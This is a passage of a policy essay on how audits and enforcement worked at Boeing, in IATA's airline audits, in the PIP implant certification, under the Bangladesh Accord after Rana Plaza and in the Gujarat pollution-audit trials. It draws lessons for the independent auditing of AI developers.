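Before the October increase, inspectors extensively reviewed the production lines, Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. For the next increase, Boeing tested its factories at the higher rate and then went through a final "capstone review" with the FAA, according to AviationPros. Boeing plans to raise production in steps of five planes a month, at least about six months apart, and CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* gives its next goal. Some of the extra planes will come from a new production line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported on November 23 that the line still had to pass an FAA audit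 before it could start deliveries. Because deliveries depend on that audit, Boeing has a reason to fix any problems the auditors find.

The return of certification work to Boeing went better than the attempt in 2023. The FAA (2025) had Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates on alternating weeks, which allowed a rough comparison. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the two had comparable findings after eight months. If Boeing's employees had been overlooking defects to speed up deliveries, they should have found fewer than the FAA inspectors did. But they knew the FAA was comparing results, and may have been more careful than they will be in five years.

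This comparison reveals little about whether the planes have improved, because both groups could be finding equally few defects or equally many. The FAA (2026) cites "consistent production quality", and Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the company's performance indicators "very positive" in Lynnwood Times' *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX Production increase to 47 aircraft monthly* (2026). Neither phrase comes with a number. The inspector general's count of problems per plane stops in July 2023. The FAA could largely answer this question by repeating the 89 product audits of 2024 and publishing the failure rate, but it apparently hasn't done so.

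Boeing once hoped to build 57 MAX planes a month at its factory in Renton, Washington. Ortberg now says it can't do that "with our current safety and quality processes", which is why it needs the Everett line. Boeing is probably following those processes if it is giving up factory capacity for them.

### How much of this was the cap?

The cap threatened Boeing with a much larger loss than any fine. As a rough illustration, if a MAX sells for $50 million, delivering five fewer a month reduces monthly sales by $250 million. Airlines would still buy those planes eventually, but Boeing could wait years for the money, since customers ordering a MAX in 2026 couldn't expect delivery until the 2030s. Yamat and Funk noted that the fines the FAA sought in 2025 came to $3.1 million.

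Under the cap, Boeing had to persuade the FAA to raise the limit, and it lost money when the agency was slow or understaffed. When a regulator instead has to build a case before it can impose a penalty, the company benefits from every month the case takes.

But for more than a year, the cap did not limit production. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that output in 2024 fell well below 38 a month because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. Until then the cap reduced its sales little, if at all, though managers had reason to prepare because they knew they would later need the FAA's permission to exceed it. By the autumn of 2026, the FAA was not the main constraint either. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737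 MAX* reports that slow wing production was delaying a steady rate of 47 a month.

Other things changed too. The accident drew heavy press coverage to Boeing's factories, Ortberg replaced Dave Calhoun as chief executive in 2024, and Boeing took over most of Spirit. Any of these could have improved quality without a cap, and there is no comparable manufacturer that went through the same changes without one.

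Customer pressure is a weaker explanation, because airlines surely complained but kept ordering. Boeing had more than 6,200 planes on order in April 2026, and Stephanie Pope, the head of its commercial business, said that "demand is not our issue" (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). An airline that cancels has to join another long queue, so *qL*, the expected commercial loss from leaving a problem unfixed, may be small for Boeing even after a frightening accident.

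A heavy financial loss also can't be the whole explanation. The grounding after the crashes cost Boeing far more than the cap did, and the door plug still blew out three years after the MAX returned to service. Boeing mainly had to fix the plane's software and pilot training to end the grounding, but it had to fix its factories to get the cap lifted.

The accident and the change of leadership probably account for much of Boeing's initial effort in 2024. The cap seems to better explain why the effort continued after public attention moved on, and why Boeing tested each higher production rate before asking for it. Catchpole and Shepardson call the cap unprecedented. The FAA imposed it only in response to the accident, although inspectors had been recording the underlying problems for a decade.

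### Airlines that must close their findings

Airlines have an audit with a more automatic consequence. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which covers areas including flight operations, maintenance and cargo handling. If an airline doesn't meet a mandatory standard, the auditors record a finding, and the airline must take corrective action and show them evidence of it. The airline can't join the public IOSA registry, or renew its registration about two years later, until it has closed every finding. If it doesn't follow a practice that IATA recommends, the auditors record an observation, which the airline doesn't have to act on.

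No official has to decide whether an open finding deserves a penalty. IATA requires its members to be registered, and many airlines expect it of partners whose flights they sell, so losing registration can be expensive. But only governments can stop an airline from flying, and an airline that doesn't need IATA or foreign partners can do without the registry.

IATA often points out that registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight than others. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the audit works, because careful airlines are more likely to register. They also tend to have newer planes and stricter national regulators.

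Suppose, using invented figures, that careful airlines have one accident per million flights, careless ones have three, and the audit has no effect on either. If careful airlines operate 80% of flights in the registered group and 20% in the unregistered group, the registered group will have 1.4 accidents per million flights and the unregistered group 2.6. The audit would appear to cut the accident rate by almost half.

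A fairer test would follow the same airlines before and after they registered, and compare them with similar airlines that registered later. Airlines that registered only because IATA made it a condition of membership would be especially useful, since they didn't volunteer. Even then, accidents are so rare that researchers would need many years of data, and an improvement might come from what airlines fixed before the auditors arrived. An auditor can also close a finding when the problem hasn't been fixed. Before the door plug blew out, the FAA had accepted Boeing's fixes for the procedure that should have caught the missing bolts.

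## Breast implants and garment factories: certificates before and after binding repair

European auditors of medical devices can suspend the certificate that a manufacturer needs to sell its products, a stronger power than any AI auditor would have under the laws and bills above. That power didn't protect the women who received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), because for more than seven years the auditors failed to notice that PIP was filling most of its implants with the wrong silicone. In Bangladesh, auditors visited factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed in 2013, but nobody had asked them to check whether the building was sound. After the collapse, clothing brands signed a contract that made repairs compulsory.

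### How a private body certifies an implant

A breast implant needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. For high-risk devices, a private organization called a notified body decides whether the manufacturer may use the mark. Governments designate these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out its tasks under the 1993 directive that applied to PIP:

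- audit the manufacturer's quality system, including a visit to the factory;
- examine the design of the device and certify it if it meets the rules;
- return periodically to check that the manufacturer is following the approved system;
- suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the rules, unless it takes corrective measures that ensure compliance.

The last task made repair binding. A manufacturer that refused to fix a serious deficiency would lose the right to sell the device, and no official had to bring a case first. But the auditor had to find the deficiency, and it mostly checked procedures and documents. The directive allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not routinely require either.

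### Seven years of unapproved silicone

PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. The approved implants contained medical silicone from the supplier Nusil. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP started using an unapproved gel in October 2002. TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of the quality system that month, and again in March 2004 and December 2007. It also certified the implants' design in 2004 and 2009.

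A French health agency found the gel when it inspected the factory in March 2010. According to the European Commission, an unusually high rate of ruptures had prompted the investigation, so the problem came to light through the failure of implants already in patients. TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates later that month, and PIP went into liquidation. French courts eventually convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

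Estimates of how many women had the implants vary widely. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the preliminary opinion* (2013) puts the number at about 400,000 worldwide. A Commission press release a year earlier had given the same figure as the number of implants sold, which would mean roughly 200,000 women if each had two. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports nearly a million implants. It says about 30,000 French women had them, of whom more than 18,000 had an implant removed.

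TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without recording a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German courts counted eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. The notice helped PIP, because its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

Auditors should still have been able to detect the fraud from PIP's purchasing records. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but didn't add fake purchases of the approved gel, which Nusil made. Anyone who compared the records with production would have seen that in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel and made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department that November. They could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

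TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it looks because PIP made several kinds of implant and bought many materials. An auditor would have had to identify the relevant gel and implants, then allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland also argued that until late 2009 the implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' did. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it stresses that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

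PIP's fraud was careless about the approved gel. The company bought none for a year, which stocks or cancelled orders don't explain well. Auditors who sample documents will still miss many frauds that are more careful.

An AI developer that knew when the auditor was coming could hide a problem in the same way, by switching on the missing virus filter for the week of the visit. An auditor could look for the equivalent of the gel records by comparing the computing time a company paid for with the training runs it declared.

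### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

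The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to do its job. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide when patients could claim compensation from them.

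French courts took almost a decade to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault:

- **2013.** A commercial court in Toulon finds it liable.
- **2015.** An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturns that decision.
- **October 2018.** The Cour de cassation quashes the 2015 ruling and orders a new hearing.
- **February 2021.** The Aix court now finds TÜV Rheinland liable in a separate group of cases. It accepts claims from 13,456 women and rejects 6,205 for lack of proof that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).
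- **May 2021.** A Paris court also finds it liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports.
- **May 2023.** The Cour de cassation upholds the Aix court's finding of negligence but quashes its award of damages. The Aix court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. A court in Lyon has to decide the damages again.

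The February 2021 ruling had awarded each woman a provisional €3,000, for a total of about €40 million. Later awards to smaller groups were higher per person. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an average of €16,555 for 13 women. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) describes an order to compensate 605 women, which works out at about the same amount each. The Cour de cassation confirmed twice more in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or targeted inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

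Sums like these should make a certification company more careful, but courts imposed them so long after the visits that the auditors of 2004 had little reason to fear them. Liability may also reward auditors for examining less. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the 2018 ruling relied on the auditors' statement that they had checked the raw material records. Auditors who had never opened those records could have argued that they had no evidence to act on. A legislature that wanted to rely on liability would therefore need to specify what the auditor must examine. The July FRONTIER Act would remove most of this pressure anyway by making IVOs immune from nearly all such claims.

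### Unannounced visits become compulsory, perhaps not for long

In 2017 the EU replaced the 1993 directive with a regulation that requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers of the riskier devices every year and to visit them without warning at least once every five years, testing product samples. Casus Consulting's *EU MDR/IVDR Unannounced Notified Body Audits of Manufacturers and Their Suppliers* notes that notified bodies did unannounced audits under the old rules too, but now face more scrutiny over whether they do them.

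There is very little public evidence on whether the new visits catch more problems. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. The reasons included bad results from unannounced audits, but also bankruptcies, discontinued products and customers who moved to another notified body. Without a count for each reason, the total is almost useless for measuring detection. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because failed audits could fall if manufacturers had improved or if they had learned to hide problems better.

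In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making surveillance audits less frequent and limiting unannounced audits to "for-cause" ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Under the definition in *MDR Update Risk adaptive surveillance* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, a notified body would need specific information that something might be wrong, such as a serious incident, an earlier deficiency or data from devices in use. The consumer group BEUC objects in *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) that unannounced audits shouldn't need a cause.

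BEUC has the better argument about frauds like PIP's. The auditors had grounds for a surprise visit in 2004, but those grounds were in records whose meaning they had missed. Under the proposal, an auditor who misses the first sign would also lose the routine surprise visit that might have revealed the problem anyway. The argument for the change is mainly that it would save money, since most manufacturers aren't hiding anything. The EU could limit costs by keeping a small number of random visits.

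### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Its owner had added floors without proper permission, and the building had been designed for shops and offices rather than heavy machines and generators.

Auditors had visited at least two of the factories. TÜV Rheinland had checked Phantom Apparels in 2012 against a code of conduct that European retailers used, and Bureau Veritas had audited another factory for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. These were social audits, which cover matters such as wages, working hours, child labour, fire exits and extinguishers. Brands had started buying these audits in the 1990s, when campaigners accused them of using sweatshops, and the checklists reflected those accusations.

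The audits did not cover structural safety, mostly because assessing it is a different kind of work. A social auditor spends a day or two interviewing workers and reading payroll records. An engineer needs the drawings, the weight of the machines and sometimes concrete samples to judge whether a building can carry its load. The brands assumed that the local authorities had checked this before issuing building permits. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights later complained that TÜV Rheinland's report had nonetheless described the building's construction as good. If so, the report was worse than one that left construction out, because a buyer could have taken it as reassurance.

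Survivors and relatives tried to sue Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Canada. An Ontario court dismissed the case in 2017, and an appeal court agreed the following year. One difficulty was that Loblaw had hired Bureau Veritas for a limited social audit, so Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the structure. In France, by contrast, TÜV Rheinland was liable for missing a sign of something it was supposed to check. An auditor faces much less legal risk from a danger that its client left out of the contract, so it has little reason to ask for a broader audit.

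The day before Rana Plaza collapsed, an engineer inspected the building, where large cracks had appeared, and warned that it was unsafe. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. The factory managers, who had orders to ship, told their workers to come back the next morning. The engineer had warned the people who could act, but he couldn't close the building himself, and the workers had no union strong enough to refuse for them.

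### How the Accord made repairs compulsory

Three weeks after the collapse, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined, most of them European, including H&M and Inditex, which owns Zara. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with about two million workers.

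It worked in stages:

1. **Inspection.** Engineers working for the Accord, not for the factory or a single brand, examined its fire safety, wiring and structure. If they thought a building might collapse, a government review panel could close it.
2. **Corrective plan.** The factory and its buyers agreed on a list of repairs with a deadline for each. The Accord published the list on its website and updated it as work progressed.
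3. **Verification.** The Accord's engineers returned to check the repairs. A letter from the factory was not enough.
4. **Money.** Brands had to negotiate terms that made the repairs financially feasible. They could offer loans, higher prices or larger orders, or pay for the work themselves. Factories had to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed the building.
5. **Exclusion.** A factory that refused to make repairs received a series of warnings. After the last one, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
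6. **Arbitration.** If the unions thought a brand had broken its own promises, they could take the dispute to a committee on which unions and brands had equal votes, and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The brands had signed the Accord and could end up owing money if they let their suppliers delay repairs. The factories hadn't signed it, so nobody could sue them under it for failing to install a fire door, but they could lose most of their customers.

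The fifth stage put more pressure on a factory than any brand could have alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that repairs cost a factory $300,000 and that it expects to earn $500,000 from all its Accord customers over the next few years. If it sees an 80% chance that they will all leave together if it refuses, the expected cost of refusing is $400,000, so it makes the repairs. If there is the same 80% chance of losing only one brand, which accounts for a fifth of those earnings, the expected cost is $80,000, and the factory looks for a less demanding customer instead.

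### The repair record

By the autumn of 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, an average of over 70 per factory. Almost every factory needed repairs. Common problems included lockable exits, missing fire doors, overloaded floors and unsafe wiring.

Most factories missed the deadlines in their repair plans, many by years. They had to import certified fire doors and sprinklers, wait for the few qualified structural engineers and find the money for the work. When the first Accord ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. The share passed 90% before a local body took over the work in 2020.

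In these percentages, a missing exit sign and a weak column each count as one hazard. The expensive repairs, such as fire alarms, sprinklers and stronger columns, tended to come last. By mid-2018, fewer than 200 factories had finished every repair on their original list. Still, the factories fixed a larger share of their hazards than Silicon Valley Bank fixed of its supervisors' findings, and with far less money.

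The unions used arbitration twice. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, whose names remain confidential, for failing to make their suppliers repair on time and to help them pay for it. Both brands settled after the tribunal in The Hague agreed to hear the cases. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund that supports workers. The repair money came to about $13,000 a factory, too little to install many sprinklers. The cases probably mattered more as a warning to other brands that the unions could enforce the contract.

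No building covered by the Accord has collapsed. But in July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the programme, and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers hadn't inspected the boiler because boilers were not on their list. The next version of the Accord added them.

### The Alliance, and factories outside both programmes

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord, largely because they didn't want unions to be able to bring claims against them. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, required corrective plans, helped some owners obtain loans and excluded factories that didn't make progress. But unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration over repairs.

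When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs and 428 factories had finished their original plans. By these figures it did at least as well as the Accord, which makes it harder to argue that binding arbitration explains the Accord's results.

The comparison is imperfect, however. The two programmes shared many factories and accepted each other's inspections, so pressure from Accord brands helped improve the Alliance's figures. The Alliance was also smaller, with several hundred factories, and its members might have promised less if the Accord hadn't existed. Both programmes also improved their averages whenever they excluded a factory. If 80 of 100 similar factories fix 95% of their hazards and the other 20 fix 10%, the average is 78%. Excluding those 20 raises the average to 95% without making anyone safer, and people may still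 work in the excluded factories, making goods for other buyers.

A government programme supported by the International Labour Organization covered factories that supplied neither group, and assessed around 1,500 of them. These factories also had inspections and repair plans, and Rana Plaza had made Bangladesh's whole garment industry notorious, yet by 2019 they had made well under half of their repairs. Inspections and bad publicity were evidently not enough. But these factories were often small subcontractors in rented buildings, with less money and no famous customers, so they would probably have been slower under any programme.

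*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved more in the garment industry. This supports the view that the pressure as a whole improved conditions, but the study doesn't separate the Accord's effect from everything else that happened to the industry at the time, including the other programme, a higher minimum wage and brands' new caution about subcontractors.

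*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Laura Boudreau, 2024) reports the best experiment, run with the Alliance at 84 of its factories. The law required each factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers, and the Alliance enforced this rule at a randomly chosen group of them. Those factories complied more with the law than the rest, and their committees worked slightly better, without a significant loss of efficiency. The improvements came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Because all 84 factories were in the Alliance, the results show only what extra enforcement added for factories that already faced losing their customers over unsafe buildings.

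### Which part did the work?

The threat of losing customers probably did the most to get factories repaired. Most repairs were completed under the Accord and the Alliance, which both carried that threat, but not under the government programme, which didn't. Boeing responded to a similar threat when it needed the FAA's approval to increase production.

It is harder to judge how much a lack of money delayed repairs. The Accord required brands to make repairs affordable, but many owners said they paid for nearly everything themselves. Mark Anner, a labour researcher at Penn State, calculated in 2018 that the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13% since the collapse. Brands were asking their suppliers to spend more on safety while paying them less. Lack of money surely explains part of the delay, and a larger penalty won't speed up a repair that a factory can't afford.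 This would be a smaller problem for the largest AI developers, which can afford a virus filter.

Publicity got the brands to sign, since few would have accepted such a contract a month before the collapse. But publicity doesn't easily explain why factories were still installing fire doors five years later, when most shoppers had stopped thinking about Rana Plaza. The contract let the unions keep up the pressure after press coverage faded, and published repair plans let them see which brands' suppliers were behind. So arbitration may have done more to keep the brands interested than to speed up any particular repair. The Alliance's record suggests that brands could stay interested for five years without arbitration, at least while a stricter programme was running alongside.

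The Accord also needed Bangladesh's permission to work there. A factory that had lost its customers under the programme took the Accord to court, and in 2018 judges ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. After months of negotiation, the Accord agreed to hand over its inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which began work in June 2020. Factory owners have a third of the seats on the council's board, alongside the brands and the unions, so they now help to run the inspections of their own buildings. The unions can still bring claims against a brand, because the new international agreement that brands and unions signed in 2021 kept binding arbitration.

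## Gujarat: two randomised trials of audits and inspections

From 2009 to 2011, researchers ran two randomised trials with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. These trials tested cause and effect more directly than the Boeing and Accord cases, where the production cap and the repair contract were not imposed at random and their effects are hard to separate from everything else that happened after the disasters. Pollution fell in the trial that changed who chose and paid the outside auditors of industrial plants. The other trial doubled the rate of government inspections, with little effect on pollution.

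### An audit that nobody trusted

The Gujarat High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Highly polluting plants, many of them textile factories, had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and recommended improvements. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), which could fine or close a plant that broke the limits. The GPCB used its powers fairly often, and in the year before the trial it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants studied.

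The court had also tried to keep the auditors honest. They needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

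The GPCB thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit, arguing that the GPCB did not follow up on the reports.

### What the first trial changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under a reformed system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

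- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
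- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The pollution limits and the GPCB's powers stayed the same. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

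### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The auditors were evidently making up many of the numbers, since their readings clustered just below the limit and the back-checks didn't. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants were spending as little as possible on pollution control, or if officials had set the limit to suit the plants, but then the back-checks should have shown the same pattern. A reading just below the limit kept the client legal and was less likely to attract attention than a remarkably low one. Auditors also missed many very low readings that the back-checks found, probably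 because inventing a legal number was cheaper than measuring the real one.

The reform made the reports much more accurate:

| Share of readings, second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Smoke particles: 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
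| Smoke particles: 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The gap in the third row, which measures false reports of compliance, shrank by about 80%. However, auditors under the reformed system still reported too many smoke readings just below the limit.

The same audit firms, with the same certificates, reported more pollution when the plant could not choose or pay them and someone might check their work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The difference therefore did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

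This is evidence against laws that rely mainly on licensing auditors, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified, rotated and liable to lose their certificates. The GPCB might have achieved more with these safeguards if it had read the reports carefully, but it had little reason to read reports it expected to be false.

### How much pollution fell

About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, and it lets researchers combine readings for pollutants measured in different units.

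One of the wastewater tests, for example, measures how much oxygen bacteria use as they break down the waste. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, the average was 191 milligrams per litre, the standard deviation was 203 and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, or a little over a fifth of the average. But a plant starting at the average would still have almost five times the legal limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

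The size of the fall is uncertain, as the published margin of error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also widened the difference between the groups. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples also showed very high pollution. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

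Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

The reductions came from the plants with the highest readings. Below about the 80th percentile of pollution, the estimated effect was close to zero.

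The GPCB's penalties similarly depended on how far a plant exceeded the limit. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the GPCB threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Suppose one plant is more than ten times over the limit and another is slightly over it, and that each could install treatment equipment for $5,000 and would lose $20,000 from such a penalty (both figures are invented). Once the GPCB receives an honest report, the dirtier plant faces an expected penalty of more than $14,000 and the other faces less than $2,000, so only the dirtier plant buys the equipment.

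For that second plant, the reformed audit carried almost no sanction. Its auditor became more honest, but Duflo and colleagues found little sign that plants like it polluted less. In Illinois, an accurate report on the missing virus filter would have the same weakness if the developer had never promised to install one.

Fear of penalties fits the pattern well, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The penalty figures come from government inspections, and the researchers did not show that the GPCB punished more plants because of the new audit reports. Plants may have cleaned up because they expected it to. Some may also have learned from auditors who now took measurements, or the dirtiest plants may have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

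### Why the reforms come as a package

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the trial can't show how much each reform contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

Some parts would probably also fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would find plenty of willing clients even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and go on inventing numbers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

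The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, and that feedback may have had an effect too.

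Governments have since adopted parts of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, the GPCB approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie's list does not include accuracy pay. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national rules for environmental audits also provide for random assignment. Nobody has separated the effects of the package's parts, so these versions may not work as well as the original. Duflo and colleagues also note that effects could fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

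### Twice as many inspections

The second trial tested a simpler idea: sending government inspectors to plants more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that they and the GPCB doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The GPCB also had to assign the extra visits at random rather than send inspectors where it expected problems.

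Inspectors found more violations, but the effects were small. In an earlier, 2014 version of the paper, the researchers reported that the GPCB was more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

In a summary published with the trial's data, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain that the extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the GPCB chose for itself, and that the GPCB reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters. They reject the obvious explanation, that the regulator was timid, because they found that the GPCB followed up on inspections in the same way in both groups.

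The GPCB already targeted its inspections heavily. Plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices and estimated that an inspection assigned by the GPCB reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This figure comes from simulations rather than a direct comparison in the trial, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

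Even so, the GPCB had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An honest annual audit is one way to improve monitoring. The reformed audits gave the GPCB better readings from many plants, including extreme polluters it might have overlooked, whereas most of the extra inspections went to plants it had little intention of punishing severely. In terms of the earlier condition for fixing a finding, the reformed audits raised *p*, the probability of a sanction, for plants where *S*, the cost of the sanction, was already high. This required the GPCB's existing powers but no new ones.

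Random selection worked well for auditors because plants had been using their choice of auditor to get false reports. It worked badly for inspections because it replaced the GPCB's own judgement, which had been finding the worst polluters. Regulators don't always choose what to inspect that well, as the FAA's inspectors showed at Boeing.

### Applying this to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. The Illinois law and the July FRONTIER Act keep that arrangement for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) instead favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that auditors not chosen by the developer get access to models before full release.

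Brundage and colleagues would instead manage the conflict of interest with public registers of auditors' financial ties and limits on the other services auditors can sell to a developer. They also cite evidence that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it. The Gujarat trial suggests that a legislature should not rely on these safeguards unless someone also repeats part of the auditor's work. The trial didn't test them, though, so it doesn't show that they would fail.

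Public appointment has drawbacks too. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of auditors. Private auditors might also get less access to sensitive evidence than a government body would, and might need security clearances. An appointed auditor could still have a conflict of interest if it sold the developer other services.

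Random assignment would be less effective with so few companies. If there were only three qualified assessors, a developer would have a one in three chance of drawing the most lenient one each time. Changing assessors every year would also waste much of the time they spent learning how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, and the same would make sense here. A developer still couldn't dismiss its assessor for a critical report, and X's change of auditor suggests that this protection is useful.

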